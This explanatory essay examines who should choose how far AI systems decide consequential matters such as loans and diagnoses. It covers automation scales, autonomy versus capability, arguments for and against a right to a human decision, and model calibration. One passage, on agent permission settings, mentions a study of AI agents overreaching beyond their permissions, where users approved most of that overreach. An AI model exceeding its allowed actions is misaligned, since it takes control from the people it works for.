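# Choosing How Much AI Decides: Individual Choice over Automation in Consequential Decisions

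## What is being chosen, by whom, and about whose life

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to help make consequential decisions, meaning those that seriously affect a person's life, such as decisions about credit, work, health, housing, benefits or liberty. People also hand their own decisions to AI systems, from sorting invoices to managing savings. In both settings, the institution or the software company usually chooses how much of the decision the system makes and how good a system to use. Whether the individual should choose instead, and for which decisions, is an open question in law, ethics and AI product design.

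Suppose Joan, who repairs boilers, wants to borrow $30,000 for a second van, and her bank lets her choose how it will decide. In the first option, a model reads her application and credit history and approves or refuses the loan, and no employee looks at the file. In the second, the same model produces a score and a recommendation, and a loan officer decides. In the third, the officer decides without a model. The result matters a good deal. As Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues (2024) point out in *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a bank's automated approval system determines who in a community can start a small business or afford college, with lasting effects on wealth.

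Joan is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The bank operates the model. Her three boxes differ in the degree of automation, or how much of the decision the machine makes. If she ticks the third box, she uses an opt-out, and a human decides from the start. In human review, the model has already refused her and she asks an officer to look again, so the officer starts from a refusal. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House science office published in 2022, called for both human alternatives and recourse.

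### The degree of automation

Three boxes make a coarse scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, made a finer one, with ten levels for dividing work between a human operator and a computer. They were studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles, where an operator at the surface had to steer a mechanical arm through murky water with a delayed signal, and a computer could take over part of the job. Most people now know the levels from the version by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Here are the levels in paraphrase, each applied to Joan's loan.

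| Level | What the computer does | Joan's loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The officer reads the file and decides |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | A screen lists every loan the bank could make her |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists three that fit her income |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends approval at 9% |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | One click by the officer sends the contract |
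| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The contract goes out at 5 p.m. unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The contract goes out and the officer gets a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human on request | The officer can look the case up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only when its program so determines | The officer sees only the cases that the software flags |
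| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | Nobody at the bank sees the file |

Joan's first box could be anything from level 7 to 10, her second is level 4 or 5, and her third is level 1. The step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most, because from level 6 onwards something happens to Joan unless a person intervenes, rather than only after a person acts.

A decision usually involves several jobs, but the ten levels treat it as one. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided it into four functions, which are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can combine different levels. At Joan's bank, software might fetch her credit record and compute a score, an officer might choose, and a payment system might then transfer the money. On their account, automation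 changes people's work as well as replacing it, and they advised designers to judge any such arrangement first by its effect on the performance of the people in it, then by the machine's reliability and how serious its consequences could be.

Joan's third box looks odd once the four functions are separated. An officer who decides "alone" will still open a credit report that software at a credit bureau compiled and very likely reduced to a number. If Joan wants no machine in her decision, she has to say at which stage, because a bank that promises her a human only at the third stage has promised less than she may think.

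AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as browsing the web, running code or operating other software, have prompted a new round of scales. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define theirs by the role that remains for the user:

- An operator plans and drives the work, and the agent helps when called on.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any moment.
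- A consultant gives preferences and expertise to an agent that leads. The consultant can comment and ask for changes but may have no means of taking control.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password, or reaches a consequential action that requires sign-off.
- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and can do nothing else.

To show that the levels are design choices, Feng and colleagues describe one agent, with the same model and tools, handling the same request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) at all five levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents by risk, uses the scale's five roles and requires stricter governance at the higher levels.

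Where a system falls on any of these scales depends on how people behave as well as how the software is configured. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose five tiers for banking, from T0 to T4. A card-fraud system that approves or declines payments within milliseconds, under pre-set rules, belongs at T4. A loan-origination agent that pulls credit, verifies income and fills in the application, but pauses for approval before each entry into the bank's systems, belongs at T2 only if the approval log shows that reviewers take their time and sometimes edit or reject proposals. If the log shows that they approve reflexively, Hsu and colleagues move the agent up to T3, whatever its settings. They also suggest testing reviewers by inserting proposals that are wrong but harmless, intercepting them before they take effect, and counting how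 many the reviewers catch.

When a person makes the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation, they may only be signing off on what the AI decided. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who decides on a loan after an algorithm has assessed the customer, and warns that people may follow a computer's recommendation because it seems rational or infallible. Whether the AI recommends or decides also matters legally, because European data-protection rules single out decisions that a machine makes alone.

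### Autonomy and capability

Joan's form leaves out a second choice: how capable the model should be. Capability is how well a system performs the task, and it can vary independently of autonomy, which is how much the system may do unsupervised. The two are easy to confuse because people tend to give better systems more autonomy.

A system's level of automation doesn't depend on how capable it is. Suppose the bank's model is a single line of code that refuses anyone who has missed a payment in the past twelve months. If the code automatically sends the refusal letter, the system operates at level 10. If the bank instead licenses one of the strongest models on the market to read three years of Joan's accounts, estimate what a second van would earn, and write a four-page memo for an officer, the system is far more capable but operates at level 4, because the officer reads the memo and decides.

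Feng and colleagues also distinguish an agent's autonomy from its capability. A highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, while a much weaker one can work alone on a simple, well-defined task. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools built for agents, treats autonomy as a matter of how someone has configured the system, not which tools it can reach. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists autonomy as one of four properties of an agent, alongside efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

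Usage is not settled, however. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition even of the word "agent". *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines autonomy as "a capability boundary", meaning the most complex class of tasks that an agent can complete from end to end with acceptable reliability. This definition is useful for measuring what an agent could do unsupervised, but it is a poor guide to Joan's situation. It gives the one-line rule almost no autonomy, even though the rule may refuse people all day without anyone checking.

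Keeping the two apart also makes it easier to understand what somebody wants, which a ticked box alone doesn't show. Joan may tick the third box because she suspects the model is bad at judging the self-employed, in which case a better model, with evidence that it is better, might change her mind. Or she may want a person to hear her out however good the model is, in which case no improvement in the model will help.

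### Three kinds of chooser

When people delegate, they hand over a decision that was theirs to make. Joan does this when she lets an agent run her bookkeeping, and she chooses how much it decides through a product setting. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes three common designs: the user approves each action, a model reviews the actions automatically, or the user writes rules in advance. The study tested a version of the third design in which users marked kinds of action as "allow", "ask" or "never".

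People use and revise such settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, asks by default for approval of every action. Anthropic's study of its use, reported in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced users increasingly let it run without manual approval, though people still give it less latitude than the models can handle. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the same users also interrupt more often when something looks wrong. This is roughly how one would hope people learn to delegate, by starting strict, watching, loosening the setting, and stepping in when needed. But in the study of permission rules, participants set most of their rules to "ask" and then themselves approved most of the overreach that got through.

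At the bank, Joan is the subject of the AI's decision, not its user. *Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025) separates personal AIs, which act for us, from institutional AIs, which make decisions about us. The scales of automation fit the first kind much better than the second. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request for the agent's services. For a loan model, that is the bank, so the "collaborator" or "approver" on the scale is the loan officer, and Joan does not appear on it. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, finds the same gap in the literature on human oversight, which usually centres on the judge, physician, caseworker or recruiter who works with the system. Ji asks whether the person being judged has any room to understand, question and reshape the judgment.

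A software company needs little more than a menu to give Joan a choice over her bookkeeping agent. The same choice is much harder to grant at the bank. The loan process belongs to the bank, so the third box is a real choice only if the bank keeps enough officers who can judge a loan without the model to serve everyone who asks.

Her aims differ as well. She wants her invoices to be right because she pays for most of the errors, but she wants the bank to approve her loan. If the loan officers become known for being more lenient than the model, she has reason to choose them whether or not they judge better, and the bank bears the loss on bad loans.

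She can also watch the bookkeeping agent for a month and tighten a setting after a mistake, but she applies for the van loan once, gets one answer, and never learns what the answer would have been if she had ticked a different box. She can't read the approval logs that would show whether the officer on the second route decides anything. And if a plumber with an identical file ticks a different box and gets a different answer, the bank has to explain the difference to whichever of them it refused.

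Society also chooses. Through legislatures, regulators and courts, it can set a permitted range of automation within which individuals and institutions make their own choices. It could forbid level 10 for loan refusals, or require every bank to keep the third box available. Leaving the matter to the banks is also a choice, and it puts the bank's preference in place of Joan's. Some limits come from the task itself. No human can check each card payment within milliseconds, so opting out of automated fraud control would have to mean slower payments or less protection. Joan has a say in the permitted range only as one voter among millions, and the range also binds people who would have chosen differently.

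### Four answers to Joan's form

One view is that Joan has a right to a human decision on anything this consequential, even if a machine would decide as well or better. A second is that the bank owes her the best decision available, whether a person or a machine makes it. A third is that Joan should be able to choose the degree of automation, and perhaps also how capable the model is. A fourth is that society should settle the matter with rules that apply to everyone, including Joan and the bank.

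## The case for a right to a human decision

If Joan wants a loan officer to decide only because officers judge loans better than the bank's model, she loses that claim once the model judges them better. A right to a human decision therefore has to rest on a reason that holds even when a machine would decide better. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several foundations for this right, and they support different remedies. Some support letting Joan opt out of the automated decision. Others support human review after the model refuses her, or a ban on automating the decision, which would apply even if she preferred the model.

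Every version of the case faces the objection that human deciders have flaws too. A loan officer may have forty files to clear by five o'clock, follows the bank's written criteria, and can't always explain why an applicant seemed a poor risk. The legal scholar Aziz Huq uses such comparisons in his critique of a right to a human decision. How much the objection weakens the case depends on what the right is for.

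### Judges who could be judged

People usually defend human involvement on the grounds that humans catch errors of interpretation, some of them disastrous, that machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, find this argument plausible for now but expect it to weaken as the technology improves. They base their own case on a principle of democratic equality they call role-reversibility. In a democracy, they argue, the people who make decisions should be exposed to decisions of the same kind, so that judge and judged could always swap places. A juror who votes to convict lives under the same criminal law and may one day be tried by a jury herself. Because of this, her verdict is a judgment by one citizen on another, and part of how citizens govern themselves.

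The criminal jury is their main example. They claim that role-reversibility explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons to keep it, though not that anyone invented juries for this purpose. They also derive a test under which the legal system will be ready for robot jurors and judges when it has robot defendants.

Their follow-up, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), describes the reason as deontic, meaning that it concerns what people owe each other rather than how well things turn out. It would therefore hold even if machines produced better results by every measure. They add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. The claim must be that mercy requires somebody who could have been in the defendant's place to choose not to punish as far as the law allows,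 since a program could hand out lighter sentences at random or whenever the file mentions a sick child.

Suppose a man charged with burglary reads that the court's model acquits more often than juries do, and asks to be tried by it. He could waive a protection that was only for him, but role-reversibility concerns how citizens govern one another, and he can't waive that for everyone else. This is an argument for a ban, at least in criminal trials, and an article in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, likewise concludes that some kinds of robotic judging should not occur. American defendants can waive a jury, but they are then tried by a judge, whom the state can also prosecute.

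The objection that human deciders can also be hasty and opaque does little to weaken the argument from role-reversibility, because a tired juror who can't explain her vote could still be a defendant. Rigid rules are a bigger problem, because a judge who must impose a fixed sentence is as role-reversible as any other judge but cannot show mercy. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, recount that when American states made the death penalty automatic for some crimes, many juries refused to convict murderers at all. In Woodson v. North Carolina (1976), the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the offence. So defenders of role-reversible judgment have to ask for a human decider who has discretion.

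A cleverer objection is that lawmakers could build in the reciprocity earlier, when they write the rules. Legislators can go to prison like anyone else, so if they write the sentencing program and live under it, they can be judged by the same rules they make for others. The best reply is again about mercy. People show mercy to particular people, and legislators voting on a program have never met the defendant. This reply works well for sentencing but less well for questions of plain fact, such as whether the man was in the house that night.

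The argument is also too narrow to support a general right to a human decision. Joan's loan officer may well apply for loans herself, but a bank that turns Joan down isn't exercising self-rule on behalf of citizens. An immigration officer who is a citizen will never be in the applicant's position, so if role-reversibility is required there, the current system of human officers fails the requirement too.

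### Exceptions to the rule

Joan may have a more ordinary complaint, that the model doesn't fit her. Her income is concentrated in winter, when boilers break, and the model was trained mostly on data from people with salaries. Cen and Raghavan base a right on complaints of this sort. They argue that a decision-maker may not presume that a data-driven rule suits a particular person, however accurate the rule is overall. Before inflicting harm, the decision-maker must take due care to rule out that the person is an exception, and it must take more care when the possible harm is greater.

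Nobody can draw up a list of the exceptions beforehand. If the bank could, it would correct the rule for those people. Cen and Raghavan describe four ways in which exceptions arise:

- The data contain too few people like her.
- The model is too simple for the pattern it has to capture.
- The bank uses the model on a different population from the one that supplied the data.
- The fact that sets her apart, say a signed contract to maintain 200 boilers for a housing association, isn't among the model's inputs.

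They assess a rule by three factors. One is individualization, which is how much relevant information about the person the rule takes into account. Increasing it can make predictions less reliable, so it is not sufficient by itself. They imagine a medical model that predicts a patient's outcome from the most similar past patients. If its designer replaces current height and weight with height and weight for every year of life, the model finds closer matches but fewer of them, so each prediction rests on less evidence.

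The second factor is uncertainty, which they divide into epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data may reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from things nobody can know yet. A college can learn everything about an applicant's school record and still not know whom she will befriend, or whether she will get tutoring or take a part-time job. They say that treating the prediction as certain means holding her responsible for how earlier students performed.

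The third factor, harm, determines how much individualization and certainty the decision-maker needs. Their extreme case is a newborn whom the state might confine for life because a model predicts that the child will commit murder. Even a model with every fact available at birth couldn't justify the confinement, because too much about the child's future is still undecided. A bank needs far less certainty to refuse Joan a loan for a second van, but more than a shop needs to choose which coupons to send her.

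Before using the model, the bank would have to assess the possible harm, justify how individualized the rule is, and show that the decision accounts for uncertainty or that the human making it is told about the uncertainty. These requirements are a little surprising, given how often people propose a human decision-maker as the remedy. Afterwards, Joan could contest the result. Cen and Raghavan suggest a three-stage procedure modelled on American employment discrimination law. First, Joan shows that the bank failed in one of those duties. The bank may then answer that it couldn't have done better without significant resources or disproportionate harm to others. Finally, Joan may point to an alternative that avoids both.

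An applicant who is refused a loan doesn't have to prove that the model was wrong about her. She couldn't, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. But she can't void the refusal just by saying she is an exception. A bank that decided loans by tossing a coin would violate the right if the harm was serious, even though some of its decisions would be correct. A careful bank can respect the right and still make a mistake. Cen and Raghavan say that data-driven rules can stay in use. They propose a duty of justification and a review, which might lead to a better model, rather than an opt-out or a ban.

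They concede the point about humans, who also rely on rules and averages. Their main reply is that an organisation can apply a model quickly and repeatedly, so the same people lose out again and again. Humans make mistakes in more diverse ways, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom they cite.

A hypothetical example shows how much shared errors can matter. Suppose Joan can apply to five banks, and each wrongly refuses one creditworthy applicant in ten. If five loan officers err independently, the chance that all five refuse her is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five banks license the same model and feed it the same data, the chance is one in ten, because every bank gets the same answer, even though each bank's error rate is unchanged. Real loan officers share training and prejudices, so the chance that all five refuse her would be higher than one in 100,000, possibly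 much higher. This is still a good argument for independent decisions, but not for human ones in particular, since five models with independent errors would protect Joan as well as five officers.

Two other contrasts are weaker. Cen and Raghavan say that intuition can generally reveal the reasoning behind a human decision, while tiny changes to a model's input can flip its output. They are right about models, but an officer's stated reason may have little to do with her actual one. They also say that a judge can consider an unexpected fact, such as a defendant's dependents, while most models have fixed inputs. That limit applies to a conventional credit score, but not to a language model that reads Joan's covering letter and finds the housing association contract in it.

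Cen and Raghavan's own courtroom example shows how little a human decider may help. Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in 2013 in relation to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in it but pleaded guilty to lesser offences. The human judge who sentenced him to six years in prison and five of extended supervision had consulted a risk assessment whose method was a trade secret. Loomis argued that this infringed his right to an individualized sentence. The state's Supreme Court rejected his argument, partly because he could have denied or explained the information that went into the report. Cen and Raghavan object that this left Loomis to do the checking, and that the score's average accuracy couldn't show that it suited him.

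### Someone who can answer for it

Loomis had no explanation of why he received his particular sentence. On one view, a person owes Joan reasons for the decision in her case and must take responsibility for those reasons.

Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, describe what such an answer involves. They say a physician reasons from signs and symptoms to the hypothesis that best explains them, and can go back over the steps when a patient asks. Explaining the result is also a moral act, in which the physician has to judge how much the patient can take in, what she wants to know and where she is vulnerable, so that she can make her own choice. Ploug and Holm expected AI systems to diagnose better than physicians in some fields long before the systems could explain with that kind of sensitivity.

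Humans and machines can give fairly similar reasons for their decisions. Ploug and Holm accept "I have seen many patients with symptoms like yours" as a reason for a diagnosis. Software that retrieves the 400 most similar past cases, and reports that 380 of them had the disease, offers much the same reason, based on better records. Language models can now also word an explanation to suit a frightened patient. That explanation may not describe how the system reached its diagnosis, though the same doubt applies to doctors' explanations.

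Responsibility is a clearer difference between a physician and a model. A physician who gives a reason is committed to it. If the reason turns out to be false, she has to reconsider, and the patient can complain to the hospital, the licensing body or a court. A model holds no licence that could be taken away. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* that once AI has contributed to a plan, it isn't clear whether the clinician, the vendor or the institution answers for an error.

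For this purpose, the responsible person needn't have decided alone or first. Joan can hold an officer to account if the officer understands the model's refusal, can defend it and has the power to overturn it. Everyone should have this kind of human review. An opt-out would be an odd way to provide it, because nobody would be accountable for decisions about people who didn't tick the box. Offering a choice might even shift responsibility onto the people affected. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, one participant worried that consent would make patients, rather than health professionals, responsible for AI.

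Reviewing a decision has to involve more than running the same software again. Ploug and Holm observe that a model that is no longer updated gives the same output for the same data, so it can't provide a second opinion on its own decision. A physician can at least sometimes reconsider their own decision, although people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, which makes changing their minds difficult. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* sets a related requirement for human involvement, that clinicians have enough information and opportunity to understand a decision, intervene in it, and suspend or reverse it.

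An officer with forty refusals to explain by five o'clock will fall well short of this, and may just read out the score. The best reply is that Joan's claim was always against the bank, which must employ enough officers and give them enough time. If a rushed officer answers badly, the bank still had a duty to Joan and has failed in it. This makes the right expensive, and a bank that can't afford it will be tempted to keep the officer without requiring an explanation.

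### Refusing AI at the hospital

Ploug and Holm had earlier proposed a more direct right. A patient may withdraw from AI diagnostics and insist that physicians alone make the diagnosis and plan the treatment, though she can't demand that they work without any AI equipment. They now say the best justification for this right is political. A citizen may worry about where society is heading with AI, and refusing it in her own case lets her act on that worry. The worry must be rational and meet the standards of public reason, which roughly means that people with other values could recognise it as a reason.

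This argument requires an opt-out. A ban would leave nothing to refuse, so refusal could no longer serve as a political act, and a review comes after the machine has already taken part. The objection that humans have failings too has little force here. Someone who refuses AI on political grounds can accept that her doctor is slower and less accurate, just as someone can boycott a company without believing that its competitor makes better shoes. The rationality condition is awkward because someone at the hospital would have to judge the patient's political reasons, whereas hospitals don't ask Jehovah's Witnesses to defend their theology before refusing blood. Without the condition, though, the right is an ordinary liberty to decline, with nothing specifically political about it.

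Ploug and Holm themselves consider refusal inadequate protection against bad diagnosis. A patient who refuses a biased system escapes the bias but leaves it in place for the next patient, and she loses any benefit the system would have given her. As the systems improve, she will also face growing pressure to accept them, much as people sign consent forms out of habit to get the service they want. Ploug and Holm therefore argue for a right to a second opinion, which keeps the benefits available and helps the patient catch errors. They think this opinion could come from a physician or from another AI system substantially independent of the first, and they allow that evidence on performance and cost may eventually favour offering only the AI option. They even propose a right to a fully automated diagnosis where it is likely to produce a better outcome.

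That falls well short of a right to a human decision, but Holm (2024) still lists a right to refuse AI and receive "human only" care, along with a right to a second opinion. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination* reports a commentary, with Ploug as lead author, that calls for rights to request an explanation, to give or withdraw consent and to seek a second opinion.

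Doctors also misdiagnose people, so giving patients special rights against AI needs a further justification. Besides the repeated errors of a fixed model, Ploug and Holm cite automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's advice in place of one's own judgment, and deskilling, the loss of skills that people stop using. These are fair reasons for treating AI differently, but they also undermine the opt-out. If radiologists stop reading scans unaided, a patient who insists on an unaided reading will get a radiologist who is out of practice. One respondent in the PEG-AI survey asked whether patients could still refuse once this had happened, and another said that without an equally available alternative, the right to refuse is "not really a right that can be enacted."

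Temsah and colleagues argue that a patient has a strong claim against unwanted uses of large language models, particularly where they threaten her privacy or leave too little human oversight. If developers never validated a system on people like her, refusing it may be sensible. She has a weaker claim that the hospital should maintain a complete second pathway without AI, because that takes staff, time and equipment. They also doubt that "don't use an LLM" is a definite request when the same model may be summarising notes, retrieving guidelines and suggesting treatments. They compare the problem to that of trainees in the operating theatre, where patients have an interest in knowing who takes part and how much. A doctor should ask what exactly the patient objects to, say which uses the hospital can avoid, and be honest about those it can't.

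This is sensible advice for a clinic, but it leaves the right fragile. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* holds that a right to refuse is meaningful only if a clinically reasonable alternative exists. If, as Temsah and colleagues argue, the hospital needn't always maintain one, the right can disappear just as AI becomes standard, which is when a political objector would most want it. Existing patients' rights don't settle the matter. According to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, a patient in Britain may refuse treatment for any reason, but professionals decide how to process samples, and it is unclear whether she could stop an AI system from analysing her slides. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* finds no explicit right to refuse automated medical decisions at the EU level.

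### The Blueprint's human alternatives

Under one principle in the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human "where appropriate", and to reach a person if the system failed or they wanted to contest its effects on them. "Where appropriate" left open which decisions were serious enough to qualify, and whether the bank or Joan would judge that.

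The Blueprint was not binding, but Oesterling and colleagues note that the White House's later executive order on AI and the accompanying guidance from its budget office built on it. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the budget office replaced the guidance in April.

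## The case for the best decision, whoever makes it

The Blueprint assumed that a human alternative protects people. Aziz Huq had already questioned that assumption in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), where he tested four possible reasons for a general right to a human decision and rejected all of them. He concluded that when a machine decides badly, the government owes people a better machine, and that bringing in a human may only make things worse.

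Huq limits his argument to governments, and to decisions they make in large numbers with plenty of past data, such as welfare claims, bail and parole. He would keep machines away from moral questions, which rules out much of what courts do, and from tasks where nobody can measure what matters. For example, a machine shouldn't grade teachers if no number tracks how well they teach. Joan's bank isn't a government, but predicting repayment for thousands of applicants is the kind of task he has in mind.

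Huq also points out that humans take part in every machine decision, because people choose the training data, the inputs and the outcome to predict. If the right only required some human involvement, every bank would already comply. It has to mean that a human is involved after the machine has classified a particular person, so its value depends on what a human adds at that point.

### Accuracy and taking part

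Huq reads the evidence as showing that machines make fewer errors than humans on most predictions that both can make. Error rates are the relevant comparison because American courts don't recognise an individual right to a correct decision, even in criminal cases. They require a procedure that keeps the risk of error acceptably low over many cases. Huq sees a serious problem of equality where errors fall more heavily on one race or sex, but a human decision-maker can distribute errors just as unfairly and make more of them.

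Huq also doubts that a human decision does much to serve any interest people may have in taking part, whatever the result. A welfare claimant may have to lay out her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and may dislike her. She might find a machine less humiliating. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese defends Huq and adds that many customers already like fully automated systems. eBay settles some disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and he reports that customers who have used the system are more inclined to return than those who never had a dispute.

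Huq thinks mercy, which matters so much to Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, can't support a right to a human decision, because mercy is discretionary and nobody has a right to it. This seems too quick, since a prisoner with no right to a pardon may still have a right to ask somebody who could grant one. Huq is more careful about the claim that a state is legitimate only if citizens take part personally in its decisions. He says he doesn't find it compelling but admits that he hasn't refuted it. The argument from role-reversibility, which is also about how citizens govern each other, largely survives his critique.

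### When appeals add mistakes

People also want to take part because they have information that the machine lacks. Huq discusses what seems a perfect case for human review. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official looked into the result and found the mistake.

Huq replies that the story shows one corrected error but leaves out the errors that a general right of review would create. Other applicants, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, would also appeal after the machine correctly refused them. They have persuasive stories, and the official can't easily tell them from the Catherines. Huq calls review that does more harm than good "undue process".

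Huq gives a clearer example in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. In 2020, after the pandemic cancelled the International Baccalaureate exams, the organisation behind them estimated students' grades from coursework and past data. Huq imagines that most appeals against these grades came from wealthy parents whose children had rightly received low ones. Human reviewers would wrongly raise some of those grades, and total errors could increase.

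Appeals can create more errors than they fix, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model grades 1,000 students and gives 100 of them a grade that is too low. Two hundred families appeal, 30 of them over a grade that really is too low. The reviewers correct 80% of the wrong grades they see, but they also raise 20% of the right ones. They fix 24 errors and create 34, so the total rises from 100 to 110. The other 70 students whose grades were too low are no better off, because their families didn't appeal.

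With reviewers this accurate, appeals reduce the total number of errors only if more than one appellant in five has a real grievance. If 80 of the 200 appellants have one, the reviewers fix 64 errors and create 24, and the total falls to 60. So Huq has shown that appeals can do harm, but whether they do depends on who appeals and how good the reviewers are.

In Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, by contrast, the software made more errors alone than when humans worked with it. Between 2013 and 2015 it flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent, and about 85% of the flags were false, so most people who appealed would have had a real grievance. Humans working with the system wrongly alleged fraud about 44% of the time, which Huq calls not much better than flipping a coin. Still, across 40,000 accusations, the lower error rate would have meant about 16,000 fewer people wrongly accused.

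Huq's evidence also fits Catherine Taylor's case badly. Much of it concerns probation officers and others who overrode a risk score because they thought they could predict better. The official who helped Taylor only had to find out whether the flag was correct, which required no prediction. An agency could check disputed facts for everyone without letting its staff override the score with their own predictions.

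Huq thinks the better remedy is to repair the system. If the model leaves out a fact that matters, its designers should add it for everybody rather than wait for each person to complain. He would enforce this through compulsory audits or an ombudsman, to check whether the system as a whole makes too many errors and who suffers from them. Taylor might get little from this. Huq says an error doesn't by itself prove that anybody wronged her, just as the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt allows for some convictions of innocent people.

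### Individual treatment and wider effects

Two of Huq's four justifications remain. One is that the state should give reasons and treat people as individuals, which machines supposedly fail to do. He answers that the state often acts without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. Machine decisions also rest on reasons, which people supplied when they designed the system. And a machine can use individual evidence, while a human may rely on generalisations.

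He accepts that statistics are a poor basis for blame and explains why with an example. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. While the owner is out, a friend walks past and sees a blue screen. The owner and the friend both have good grounds to believe that the screen is blue, but only the friend would have believed something else if it had been red. Similarly, if a court fines everyone in a group because nine-tenths of its members break some rule, obeying the rule doesn't save anyone from the fine, so the fine doesn't deter people from breaking it.

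Huq thinks this matters little for predictions, such as whether someone will return for trial. He also says that deterrence is the state's interest, not the individual's. That second claim is hard to accept, because someone who obeyed the rule and was fined anyway surely has a complaint of her own.

The remaining justification rests on negative externalities, the harms that machine decisions cause to people outside the case. The state may use its powers more often because machine decisions cost less to make. Officials may trust the machine too much, large organisations may gain power over everyone else, and the law may stop developing if nobody with discretion handles the unusual cases. Huq takes these worries seriously, but he doubts that scattered individuals can fix the problems by exercising a right. He points to privacy law, where people who can refuse to share their data often give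 it away for very little. He would rather audit the machines and break up concentrations of power directly. The same doubt applies to Joan's third box, since an option that few customers use puts little pressure on a bank.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision in place of a right to a human decision. In statistics, predictions are calibrated when the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the usual example of a rain forecaster. If she is calibrated, it rains on 60% of the days for which she predicted a 60% chance.

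Suppose 1,000 people apply to Joan's bank, and 100 of them would default. To see this, imagine that the bank lends to everyone for a year and compares the results with the model's predictions:

| Predicted risk of default | Applicants | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 12 |
| 16% | 300 | 48 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 |

The model is perfectly calibrated because the share of applicants who defaulted matches its prediction in every row of the table (12 of 600 is 2%, for example). If 60 of the last 100 applicants had defaulted, the model would have been miscalibrated, and a bank that relied on its 40% prediction would have underestimated its losses.

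A rule that gives every applicant a 10% risk would also be perfectly calibrated, since 100 of the 1,000 default, but it would be useless for telling applicants apart. A bank that lends to anyone below 20% would lend to all 1,000 under this rule and have 100 defaults. It would lend to 900 and have 60 defaults if it used the first model. A bank with a 5% limit would lend to 600 people using the first model and to nobody using this rule.

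The second rule lacks sharpness, also called refinement. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that the Brier score, a standard measure for rain forecasts, reflects both calibration and sharpness. The score is the average squared gap between the prediction and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0, so lower is better. For a calibrated prediction *p*, the average squared gap is *p*(1 − *p*). The rule that gives everyone 10% therefore scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090. The model in the table scores 0.6 × 0.0196 + 0.3 × 0.1344 + 0.1 × 0.24, or about 0.076.

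An informative model can be worth using even if it is slightly miscalibrated. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) compares a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain, in a place where it rains half the time, with one who is slightly miscalibrated but right about nearly every day. The second forecaster is at least as useful for every possible decision, but an auditor who checked only calibration would prefer the first. A limited number of cases makes this problem worse, because even an informative model that reports the true probabilities will show some calibration error in each group by chance. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that under existing measures of calibration error, predicting the average for everyone can score better than reporting the true probabilities.

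Calibration can also hide errors about people like Joan. Suppose the 300 applicants at 16% include 50 self-employed people, of whom 3 default, and 250 others, of whom 45 default. The total is still 48, so the table doesn't change. But the self-employed default at a rate of 6%, and the model's estimate is more than double that. Cen and Raghavan's complaint about average accuracy applies here, and an auditor will find the problem only by checking the self-employed separately.

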